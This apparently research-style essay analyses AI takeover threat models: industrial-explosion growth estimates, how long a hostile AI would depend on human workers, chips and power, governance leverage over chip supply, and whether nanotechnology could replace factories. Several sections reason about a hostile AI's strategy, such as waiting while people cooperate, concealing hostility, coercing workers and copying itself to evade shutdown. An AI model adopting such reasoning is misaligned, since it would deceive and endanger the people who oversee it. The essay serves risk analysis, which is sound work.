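This example uses round values of g = 0.6 and v = 3, and sets s to 0.13, about the share of American GDP that goes into buildings, equipment and housing. Then gv/s is 13.8, and t is ln(14.8) ÷ 0.6, or 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1% of GDP, t rises to 12.5 years. Binder gives about five and twelve years for the same two cases. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 makes the wait less than three times as long, because most of the growth comes from the sector's own reinvestment.

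The second result is too optimistic for a small group or a lone AI. In the equation, a sector of any size can reproduce itself, but a real sector needs at least one of each kind of plant it depends on, including a chip plant that costs billions of dollars. Until it had them all, it would have to buy what it couldn't make.

Binder then divides the economy into 71 industries and computes the best investment plan for all of them, keeping people's consumption at its present level. Under this plan, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, since the economy makes little of either now. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the essential industries, and Binder treats their output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

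| Utilities output | Free labour | Robots and computing cost money | The same, with plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times leave out construction. Adding a delay of about half a year between investing in equipment and using it lengthens the fastest case from 2.4 years to about 4. If people also save and invest half of GDP, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Binder considers four to five years most plausible for the first doubling.

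This growth would be very fast, but it has a partial precedent. China's electricity output roughly doubled between 2002 and 2007 without anything like full automation. However, China could import machinery and copy established designs, and a second doubling in half the time would be new.

In the model, reusing existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, even if the planner could recover an unrealistically high share of their value. Much of the $50 trillion of fixed assets is housing, shops and hospitals, which are little use for making machines, and people are still using most of the rest. A company can still save time by converting an old car plant, but Binder is measuring how fast the whole economy's energy supply grows, not how long one product takes.

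Binder's model and Denain and Rivière's count of parts agree more closely than their headline numbers suggest. Binder's model has about 20 million robots after four years with plants running day and night. Denain and Rivière's range of 5 to 10 million new humanoids a year after three years would lead to a similar total. They differ on what limits growth because they cover different periods. Reducers limit the first few million robots. Once suppliers have caught up, the main limit is power stations and heavy machinery, which take longer to build.

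| Estimate | What grows | Speed | What must already be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | Robots made per year | To about a billion within 5 years | Car plants and their suppliers can switch to robots |
| Denain and Rivière | Humanoids made per year | To 5–10 million in 3 years | Robots are useful enough to create huge demand |
| *AI 2027* | Robots made per month | To a million by the end of 2028 | Superintelligent AI has government support |
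| Forethought | All robots and similar machines | Doubling in about a year | AI can operate robots as well as people use their bodies |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, part 1 | The whole automated economy | Doubling in about a year | Full automation, with industry already arranged for growth |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, part 2 | Energy output | First doubling in 4–5 years | Full automation, starting from today's economy |

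The last three estimates apply only once machines can do practically all physical work, which is some way off. Binder thinks growth could continue for some time even if a few tasks still needed people, but this again assumes that people are willing to do them.

A forum user who shared a Forethought podcast episode with Binder thought his analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but revealed little about how likely it was. That seems fair, because Binder compares what an economy could do with what its equipment allows, and his results don't depend on whether anyone would choose to run it that way. He does expect competition to push companies and countries to do so.

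### What conflict would change

Binder assumes that a planner can direct investment in every industry at once, that owners hand over their output, that railways and ports keep working, that existing trade continues, and that nobody attacks anything. A hostile AI could count on these conditions only while people believed it was on their side. People believe this in *AI 2027*, so the growth estimates need the fewest changes to fit that kind of takeover.

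In an open conflict, the AI would have less to invest at the start. Suppose it controlled a tenth of the investment in the earlier example, so s fell from 0.13 to 0.013. The new sector would take 8.2 years to match the old economy, up from 4.5. If attacks and sabotage also destroyed 30% of its capital each year, g would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and the time would rise to 14 years. If the sector lost 60% a year, reinvestment would only replace the losses. These percentages are illustrative, but they show that steady damage does more than a smaller initial investment to slow a sector that grows by reinvesting.

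Defence would use up output too. Weapons and fortifications don't make more machines, so in the model they would have the same effect as consumption. An economy that spent half its output on fighting would grow about half as fast.

Military history suggests industry can expand under attack for a while. The Soviet Union nearly doubled its tank output each year even as it lost territory. German arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944 despite heavy Allied bombing. It then collapsed as the bombers concentrated on fuel and railways. Output of aviation fuel fell by more than 90% between April and September 1944, and many finished aircraft had too little fuel to fly. An automated economy would depend even more on its power supply, which Binder finds is the slowest to expand.

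Loss of trade could matter as much as bombing. Binder's second model assumes that imports and exports stay at their present level. According to Denain and Rivière, the makers of robot parts, their suppliers and their customers cluster in a few Chinese industrial regions. An AI that controlled only American factories would therefore have to replace those suppliers, while one that controlled only Chinese factories would have the parts makers but might lose imported chips and oil.

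A hostile AI could offset some of these losses by taking electricity, vehicles and materials that people need. The model doesn't let the planner reduce people's consumption, which is one reason reusing existing equipment saves so little time, and Binder doesn't estimate how much faster an AI could grow without that limit. But he expects factories to employ more people in the first years of a boom, while robots are still scarce, so an AI that deprived those workers of heat and food would damage its own workforce.

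A hostile AI would therefore gain more by waiting than by fighting early, provided people kept cooperating. If industrial capacity doubled every year, waiting two years would give it four times as much. The AI in *AI 2027* reasons similarly. It could attempt a coup at the end of 2027, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it keeps working through the existing government while the number of factories grows.

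## How long an AI would go on needing people

An AI that waited for factories to multiply would need people to build and staff them. It would also need the technicians, power engineers and chipmakers who keep its own computers running. If it turned against those people too early, it could bring down its own hardware along with their economy. Some writers find this reassuring, but how reassuring it is depends on how long the AI would need people and whether they could use that need to their advantage.

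### What keeps a data centre running

An AI model has to run on chips, which need steady electricity. The chips turn nearly all of it into heat, which pumps, fans and chillers carry away. When a part fails, a technician replaces it with one that came by lorry, ship or plane from a factory, whose supply chain goes back to mines and chemical plants.

Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faults in the chips or their attached memory caused 220 of these interruptions. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would develop a fault in a year. Even if every fault were permanent and nobody replaced anything, half the chips would still work after about seven years.

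The other parts of the chain would keep working for very different lengths of time. The figures below are rough engineering estimates, and each row assumes the other parts still work.

| Part of the chain | What people do | How long it might run without them |
|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity | Deliver fuel, balance supply and demand, repair lines | Hours to days in most places |
| Backup generators | Refuel them | One to three days |
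| Cooling | Replace pumps and filters, treat water | Weeks to months |
| AI chips | Swap failed units | Years, in shrinking numbers |
| Solar panels | Clean them, replace the electronics that convert their output | Decades for the panels, 10–15 years for the electronics |
| Chip plants | Maintain machines, deliver gases and chemicals | Hours to days |

An AI that destroyed this chain tomorrow would therefore lose most of its electricity within days, long before it ran short of chips. To survive, it would have to use robots to maintain power stations and buildings. To grow, it would also need to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips and construct buildings to house them. In a January 2026 post, Cotra adds less obvious tasks, such as finding new materials when old sources run out and protecting equipment from geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the sun and can damage power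 grids. Better software could let the same chips run more copies of the AI, but Cotra expects those gains to run out.

### Chip production in a few places

Chips are probably the hardest part of the chain to replace. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips used to train leading models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them almost exclusively in Taiwan, according to the IMF's magazine (2025). Rhein-Zeitung's *Warum die KI-Welt von einem Chipkonzern aus Taiwan abhängt* (2026), a German explainer, asks why TSMC is so hard to replace.

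How long an AI would need people depends partly on chipmaking equipment. The most advanced chips require machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. The blogger dnhkng writes in *The Silicon Leash* that they cost $180–380 million each and that ASML relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. A new plant to use them costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build. Even TSMC, an established chipmaker, could not meet demand although it was speeding up its expansion, its chief executive said in June (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

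Chip plants also recover slowly from interruptions. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas led the local utility to cut power to Samsung's plant in Austin. The plant took about six weeks to return to near-normal output, even though its staff were available and the rest of the world's supply chain was working.

However, the supply chain can be tougher than it looks. Chipmakers use helium for cooling and for finding leaks, and Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply before war broke out in Iran on 28 February 2026. In March, DW's *Iran war triggers helium shortage, hits semiconductor supply* (2026) warned that the shortage could slow chip production worldwide. The ratings agency Fitch warned that South Korea, home to the two largest makers of memory chips, was particularly vulnerable because it imported about 65% of its helium from Qatar (Fortune, 2026). *Helium shortage has started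 impacting tech supply chains, execs say* (Baptista, 2026) reported that by 26 March the shortage had begun to affect some production in technology supply chains.

But ten weeks into the crisis, TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reported little direct impact. TSMC recycles 80–90% of the helium it uses, buys from several suppliers and keeps large stocks. Chipmakers can evidently lose a major source of an essential gas and carry on if people can recycle it, use up stocks and buy elsewhere. An AI that wrecked the wider economy would lose those alternatives too.

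Governments can use the concentration of advanced chipmaking to their advantage. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls it "a governance asset" in *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided to. He describes an agreement under which countries would ban training runs above a certain size, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track every new chip. Inspectors could follow new production fairly easily because so few plants make advanced chips. Barnett therefore wants export controls to stop chipmaking equipment from spreading, at least to countries unlikely to accept inspections. A new way of making chips without giant plants would undermine this approach, but he thinks this is unlikely to happen soon because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to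 mature.

The concentration of chip production is much more useful for preventing a dangerous AI than for shutting down one that already exists. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a dangerous model escaped, stopping chip production would not remove the chips already in use, and at Meta's failure rate many of those would last for years. Barnett also thinks chips already sold are considerably harder to track than new ones.

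### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could keep this whole chain going by itself. In their debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. In a January post, Cotra says it might arrive within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10–20% chance of never happening, with a median estimate of fifty years.

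One of Lee's main reasons is that robots need repair. A human body can work for decades and heals after minor injuries, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. Lee bases this partly on reporting about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. Six years earlier, the robots seemed to work so well at an American university that Lee expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profit margins held them back, since the technology already worked. Even after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a human body, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion good ones.

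Cotra thinks that humanoid robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful, and how much they could do would depend on how many there are. General AI models improved rapidly at controlling robots during 2026, which supports Cotra, but Tesla's trouble in making a robot hand that lasts supports Lee.

Frequent breakdowns would matter less to an AI than to a business if robots could repair one another. Suppose each robot worked for seven days, then needed a day of repair by another robot. The fleet would do three-quarters as much useful work as one that never broke down. But the robots would need spare motors and the dexterity to fit them, and no public trial has shown humanoids maintaining each other like this.

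Lee's next reason is that the remaining human jobs are scattered. People climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and deal with whatever goes wrong at a particular mine in Chile. A robot may do 99% of such a job, but somebody has to be there for the rest. Lee accepts that AI could run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, though he isn't sure of the number. Cotra suggested that thousands might be enough alongside millions of robots.

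Cotra also guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. If the number is 20 million, machines would have to take over 99.99% of the work to bring it down to 2,000. Lee warns that the last steps are the hardest to predict. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of situations correctly, and observers found it very difficult to say when it would reach 99.99%. An AI that kept only a small population of copies could manage with a smaller economy, so it might need fewer people, but nobody has published a count.

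The third disagreement is over tacit knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. There is some evidence of similar difficulty with much simpler technology. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins reported on laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and all the laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

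TSMC's first advanced plant in Arizona shows how companies can transfer manufacturing know-how when the experts are still there. The company began building in 2021, postponed production by about a year, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, and then sent in technicians from Taiwan. Production started in late 2024, and within months the company reported that about the same proportion of chips worked as at similar plants in Taiwan. That took more than three years with the experts' full cooperation. An AI that had driven those people away would have to rediscover much of what they knew.

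Cotra suggests two ways AI could acquire this knowledge. Companies may train AI on it because automating skilled work is profitable, or AI may become good enough at learning that it can start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that replacing staff with AI would make an existing plant run much faster. Cotra replies that the larger profit would come from opening more plants, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. If AI is put to work in the plants, missing knowledge would be a serious obstacle to an AI that took over early, but much less of one to an AI that took over after years of working there.

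In a later post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes intermediate milestones on the way to people becoming unnecessary. Today, removing all the people from any major sector would cut its output by 100%. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines alone could produce something, however little. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when output would rise if people left. Cotra applies these milestones to "AI production", which includes the power stations and chip plants as well as the AI.

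To survive, an AI would need its machines to replace chips at least as fast as they failed, and a merely adequate supply chain might not manage that. But maintaining a stock of chips takes far less output than expanding it. Suppose the world's stock doubles in a year, so that the year's production equals half the final stock. Replacing 9% of that stock would take 18% of a year's production. An automated supply chain running at a fifth of today's pace would be a failure by any chip company's standards, but it could keep the existing AI systems going.

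Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if humanoid robots became much more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair, even if their hands were still poor, because people could redesign equipment to suit them. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still doing an essential part of the work. Cotra would also count specialised machines as progress, as long as automation kept spreading through the chip and power industries. Cotra's forecast for the robot route would lengthen if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years.

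This evidence does not clearly favor either forecast. Production of humanoid robots is growing very fast from a small base, but the companies publish little about how long their robots last or what repairs cost, which is the evidence Lee cares about most. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain, count the people in it and track the number over time. Until somebody does, the forty-year gap between these two informed forecasts is a fair indication of how uncertain the answer is.

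### Whether dependence protects people

*The Silicon Leash* argues that neither people nor a superintelligent AI could safely turn on the other, because the AI would need a working economy. RAND's 2025 study of extinction gives this argument some support. Its researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. The team's leader wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible.

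One of RAND's four requirements was that the AI be able to carry on without people. Killing most people would leave isolated groups alive, so the AI would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. By then, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the RAND study as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

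This is good evidence that an AI like today's could not outlast humanity, but the study covers only extinction. Someone who seizes power usually wants the population alive and working. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered a day after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed roughly 1,000 people in a country of 9 million. In a January post, Cotra considers it plausible that AI could take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical jobs.

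Occupied countries show that coerced workers can keep complicated industries going. Economic historians estimate that France handed Germany well over a third of its national output in 1942 and 1943. But Germany had an army in France and a French administration that largely cooperated, and an AI would need some equivalent. As long as it needed tens of millions of people, it could hardly coerce them all secretly. It would have to rule openly or convince them that they were working for someone else. Cotra points out that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

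People's power to refuse to work is also less useful than it sounds. If power workers walked out, AI systems on the grid would stop within days, but so would water pumps and hospitals. Switching off particular data centres would do far less harm, and Barnett notes that relatively few large ones hold most of the world's AI computing power. But people would need to know which AI is hostile and where it is running. For a dangerous AI that could copy itself to new servers, Barnett cites RAND research on measures as drastic as shutting down the internet, and warns that even those might fail. He also expects restraining AI to do more harm as the economy and armed forces come to rely on it, so people and AI would increasingly depend on each other.

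Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputes that an AI would need a working economy to survive. He imagines that everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving an AI as capable as a human genius, with one chip, one solar panel and two robots under its control. The robots salvage chips and solar panels to run more copies of the AI, and build more robots from scavenged parts. Byrnes concedes that the AI would need a long time before it could run a chip industry, but argues that it would have no deadline. He also thinks it could manage with a much simpler industry than today's, which companies have designed to keep costs down.

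A commenter objected that the robots and solar equipment depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Byrnes answered that solar panels last about 30 years and chips can last for decades with proper care. The commenter had been thinking mainly of the power grid, and he agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully. He had earlier guessed that AIs which took over before automating the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could sustain robot production.

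The failure rates above support Byrnes on chips and the commenter on grid power. But a leading AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, while a rooftop solar panel averages perhaps 70 over day and night, so each chip would need batteries and more than a dozen panels rather than one. Byrnes expects future AI to be much more efficient, which could close that gap. The robots are the weaker part of the scenario, since today's can't reliably do household chores, let alone build copies of themselves from scrap. The scenario also begins with everybody dead. If even a few thousand people survived, which RAND thinks could be enough for humanity to recover, the AI would have to protect a small and very slow rebuilding effort from them.

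Byrnes's argument therefore implies that a patient AI has less reason to fear economic collapse, but not that it could manufacture things any faster. An AI that wanted large quantities of anything within a few years would still do much better with industry intact.

### If people automate industry themselves

The most serious reply to the argument from dependence is that people may end the dependence on purpose. The interviewer Luisa Rodriguez summarises Daniel Kokotajlo's view that whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligent AI would gain enormous economic and military advantages, so the pressure to build one would be intense. Kokotajlo expects this to lead by default to AI takeover and human extinction, much as in *AI 2027*, because the AI could pursue its goals better without people.

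In this case, companies and governments would already have converted the factories, trained the AI on the workers' knowledge and connected it to the machines, so the AI wouldn't have to break into a plant, retool it or deceive its suppliers. The conversions would still take months or years, but they would happen before the takeover and with everyone's help. Cotra expects that by the time AI production reached supremacy, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and thinks AI systems could then easily take over if they wanted to.

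An AI's dependence on people would still delay it on this route, because people would have to automate a great many industries first. Cotra doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry's own automation by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job and then stop, because paying a person to do the rest is cheaper. If he is right, ordinary cost-cutting would leave people in essential positions all along the chain, without anyone planning it as a safeguard.

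A hostile AI would have a reason to replace the last human workers even at a loss. Automating jobs that people do more cheaply could therefore be a warning sign, although a company might also do it because it couldn't find staff. Cotra expects a period when machines do most of the work and nobody can tell whether the few remaining people are still essential. Barnett sees the same problem for governments, which may lose the ability to restrain AI before they realize it.

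## Whether nanotechnology could replace factories

All the routes described so far depend on industry that people built. Even the lone AI in Byrnes's thought experiment starts with a chip, a solar panel and two robots. Some writers on AI risk think a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could do without most of this industry by inventing molecular nanotechnology, molecule-sized machines that could build things, including more machines like themselves.

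If nanotechnology could replace factories, the time a car plant takes to retool would hardly matter. The AI would need one working machine, some raw material and a source of energy. But Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) looked into the technology and found "little consensus about its feasibility", or about how or when anyone might develop it.

### Drexler's molecular assemblers

The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 that factories could build smaller factories, and so on down to the scale of atoms. Eric Drexler turned this into a detailed proposal in the 1980s. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), a cover story in Chemical & Engineering News, printed an open letter in which Drexler defined molecular assemblers as proposed devices that guide chemical reactions "by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision".

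In ordinary chemistry, huge numbers of molecules collide at random. In Drexler's method, called mechanosynthesis, a device would press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot so that a bond forms only there. *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler's book, describes a factory that would work this way and fit on a desk. Tiny positioning devices would join molecules into parts, conveyors would carry the parts to larger devices, and the finished products could include more factories.

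Such a factory could be fast because small parts don't have far to travel. An arm a millionth as long can make about a million times as many movements a second. Even so, one arm placing a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to build a gram of carbon, which contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. Making a kilogram in a day would take nearly 600 trillion arms. Nobody could build that many one by one, so the proposal depends on machines that make more machines.

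### Yudkowsky's "lower bound"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the idea to AI takeover. *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes a scenario in which an AI gets onto the internet and orders custom-made proteins from companies. It pays or persuades someone who doesn't know it is an AI to mix them. The proteins form a crude first factory, which builds better machinery. That machinery copies itself using sunlight and air, spreads around the world and kills everyone at the same moment.

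Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model". The term has two parts, and the first is about technology. Drexler and others analysed designs that were easy to calculate, even when better ones probably existed. For example, *Nanosystems* considers computers made of sliding diamond rods because in 1992 they were easier to analyse than electronic ones at that scale. If the calculations are right, nanotechnology could perform at least as well as these designs.

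The other part is Yudkowsky's claim that if a person can think of one way to win, a much smarter opponent will find something at least as good. He doesn't predict that an AI would follow this plan. Similarly, a chess beginner can point out a winning move to a grandmaster, who may play a better one.

A plan sets a lower bound on what an AI could do only if the plan would succeed. Showing that a particular nanomachine can't work would therefore remove that example as a lower bound, but it wouldn't show that the AI had no other way to win.

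Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the idea a smaller role in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's takeover story doesn't assume that the AI can manufacture things with atomic precision, and in an online supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they say their argument doesn't depend on that ability. Their best guess is still that a superintelligence could work out how to do it, because they think the problem mostly requires thinking and don't expect testing to take very long.

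### Smalley's objection

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible for two reasons. The "fat fingers" problem is that an assembler would need several fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and the fingers wouldn't fit because they are also made of atoms. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

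Drexler replied that assemblers, like the machines inside living cells, would have no such fingers. Ribosomes, which build the body's proteins, bring molecules together in the right position. The atoms in each molecule stay attached to their neighbours, so nothing has to hold them individually.

Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but said they need water. He argued that a machine that depended on water could make things like wood, flesh and bone but not steel, copper or silicon crystals, and so could never make a radio. A machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry nobody had discovered. Drexler answered that positioning could do the job of water by bringing the right molecules together and keeping the wrong ones apart. Smalley compared this to making two people fall in love by pushing them together. He said a reaction would happen, but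 usually the wrong one, and expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

Drexler was right about the fingers, since Smalley's objection applied to a machine that Drexler wasn't proposing. Smalley also overstated the need for water, because Alexander Klibanov and colleagues had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in nearly dry solvents. But the two men could not settle by letter how many reactions would work, because Drexler relied on calculations and nobody had yet tried most of the reactions.

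Congress had meanwhile asked for a review of American nanotechnology research, and the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) considered whether factories of this kind were feasible. It concluded that theoretical calculations couldn't yet reliably predict which reactions such a factory could carry out, how fast it would work or how many mistakes it would make. It favoured funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. Both sides could find some support in the report, and few experiments were done for many years afterwards.

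### What experimenters have built

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal looked into how far the research had got. Yudkowsky had described the replicating machines as "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase titotal found almost nobody else had used. But there had been a real research programme on building with diamond-like materials. The theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration from the early 2000s. It planned to demonstrate single steps, then build complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, and it aimed to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

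Nearly all of its publications were theoretical. One simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then withdraws. The pair bonded easily to the surface, but when the tool pulled away, coming off with it took the pair less energy than staying behind. One version of the tool left the carbon in place only once in five attempts, and another never did. In a later simulation, the better version worked every time, but titotal doubted that result.

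Only one team of experimenters joined the project. Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had been publicly sceptical of Drexler's ideas, began trying to work on diamond in 2008. Moriarty told titotal that ten months of work had produced only a few poor images. The microscope scans the surface with a needle whose last few atoms must be properly arranged. On silicon, experimenters can repair a damaged needle with a voltage pulse or by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so they have to move the needle to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. The team turned to silicon, where it flipped a tiny mechanical switch.

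In 2023 the physicist Philip Moriarty said that nobody had yet used a scanning probe microscope to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure. Researchers had been pushing atoms around on surfaces since 1990, but picking them up and putting them down reliably was much harder. The blogger titotal called research into building diamond structures this way "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

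That description is now out of date. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, published in December 2025 by Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, introduced a new way to use the microscope. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors. Normally the needle is a tool that works on the surface. In the inverted version, specially made molecules on the surface are the tools, and the object being built is on the probe facing them. This helps with Moriarty's problem because chemists can make many identical tool molecules instead of repeatedly repairing a single needle.

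The company's next results came in May 2026, when *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) described placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on silicon. The researchers made patterns of several pairs, then added more on top to form short upright chains. Earlier methods had mostly produced structures that lay flat on the surface. A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) showed that molecular tools could remove atoms as well as add them. Even simple up-and-down movements produced arrangements of carbon and silicon that nobody had reported before.

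Smalley's list of workable reactions is therefore growing, and the first stage of the Nanofactory Collaboration's plan has partly succeeded, though on silicon instead of diamond. But this is still very far from a factory. Short carbon chains have no moving parts and can't build anything. One of the simplest machines in Drexler's designs, a set of gears, has about 3,500 atoms. If a tool placed them one at a time and got 99.9% of the placements right, only 3% of the sets would have no mistakes (0.999^3500). Getting nine in ten sets right would require an error rate of about one in 33,000 placements. A factory would need many such parts, and it would have to make them without a roomful of microscope equipment.

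Past forecasts in this field are also a reason for caution. In 1995 Drexler gave 2015 as a rough date for molecular nanotechnology, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would come by 2010.

### Cells, diamond and other materials

Living things contain tiny factories, which is the best evidence that such factories are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares cite algae, which are about a thousandth of a millimetre across, run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. Ribosomes inside them can make almost any protein from coded instructions. Proteins can help make other materials, as they do in wood and bone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could use ribosomes to make better tools, and use those tools to make machines from stronger materials.

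They also think evolution has left a lot of room for improvement. Protein chains fold and hold their shape mostly through weak attractions, which they compare to static cling. The bonds in diamond are at least ten times as strong. Evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so it can't easily reach designs that work only when complete. People can create such designs, which is why aeroplanes carry far heavier loads than birds.

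The blogger bhauth objected to this comparison of materials in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. A material can resist pulling or squeezing well and still shatter when hit, so strength isn't a single quantity. A large diamond crystal withstands impact less well than some protein materials, and badly joined diamond grains could crumble like sand. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say diamond is more fragile than iron.

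Weak attractions are also useful because they are easier to break. titotal compares building with strong bonds to laying bricks with glue on your hands, because the tool has to release each piece. Cells constantly take molecules apart and reassemble them, which would be harder if every bond were strong.

*The future of nanotechnology*, a 2004 Physics World article, makes a broader objection. At the scale of molecules, heat constantly shakes everything, surfaces stick together, and water feels as thick as syrup. Cells take advantage of these conditions, for instance by letting random motion carry molecules where they're needed, but rigid gears and bearings would have to work against them. The article calls Drexler's approach "the least likely to deliver results" and describes designs that copy cells as more promising, though it doesn't say that his approach breaks any physical law.

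Drexler's factories would avoid part of this problem by working in a vacuum, where no liquid hits the parts, and by using materials stiff enough to limit the shaking. Aeroplanes are weak evidence here, because they and birds work at a scale where these effects matter little. At the molecular scale, people have made electronics that switch much faster than nerve cells, but nothing that can feed, repair and copy itself.

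Yudkowsky has since mostly replaced "diamondoid" with "covalently bonded", meaning that strong chemical bonds hold the whole machine together. titotal complained that this doesn't narrow things down, because all living things are full of covalent bonds. Others think the material is a side issue. One reader guessed that superintelligent AI had about a 50% chance of producing some very powerful nanofactory, but only a 5% chance of making it from diamond. titotal gave at most a 10% chance that a diamond replicator is possible, but was over 95% confident that something more impressive than bacteria could replicate itself.

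The AI could choose another material, but the argument would then lose some of its support, because much of the detailed analysis behind the "lower bound" assumes very stiff parts that stay exactly where their designer put them. Softer machines would behave more like cells, with steps that sometimes fail and a constant need for repair. Cells prove that such machines can exist, but all known cells work in water and build a limited range of things, so they don't prove that a general-purpose factory is possible.

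### Whether reasoning can replace experiments

Even if a nanofactory is possible, an AI would have to discover how to build one, and many of the critics think this would take years in a laboratory. The founder of a molecular nanotechnology company, commenting on the debate, said that simulations aren't accurate enough to show which movements of a tool will make the right bond.

The difficulty is that electrons all affect one another. With the accurate methods the founder had in mind, computing time grows as the seventh power of the number of electrons, so twice as many electrons take 128 times as long and ten times as many take ten million times as long. With faster methods, computing time grows as the third or fourth power, but the errors can be larger than the energy difference between a reaction that works and one that fails.

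The founder exaggerated in saying that the accurate methods can't handle anything larger than helium. Chemists routinely use them for molecules with tens of atoms, but a tool and the surface around it may have hundreds. The founder also said that some of Freitas and Merkle's simulated reactions had gone differently in the laboratory.

AI has already found a way around a similar problem. Predicting how proteins fold seemed hopelessly slow until Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to do it in 2020. The founder replied that AlphaFold learned from a huge collection of protein structures that experimenters had built up over decades, and that nothing comparable exists for mechanosynthesis. An AI could learn from calculations instead, and in 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released more than 100 million of them to train such models. But these calculations were done with one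 of the faster methods, so a model trained on them would also learn that method's errors.

The founder also compared the problem to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, which no amount of thinking will reveal. That comparison is too strong, because the answer follows from equations for electrons that physicists have known for about a century, even if it takes far too long to calculate. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed in 2009 that there is almost certainly no fast method that works for every case. But a superintelligence might find shortcuts for the cases it needed, and it could design a nanofactory around reactions that are easy to predict.

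AI has become much better at mathematics since that exchange, and this could help it find such shortcuts. But a computer can check a finished proof, and a correct proof doesn't depend on physical conditions. A chemical design can still fail if a surface is dirty or a tool molecule attaches the wrong way up, and no computer program can confirm that neither has happened. AI's success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that it could speed up the design work, but much weaker evidence that the first design would work.

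In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for experimental results. But they argue that an AI could find answers in old data, run many tests at once, invent quicker tests, or build something that works whichever theory is true.

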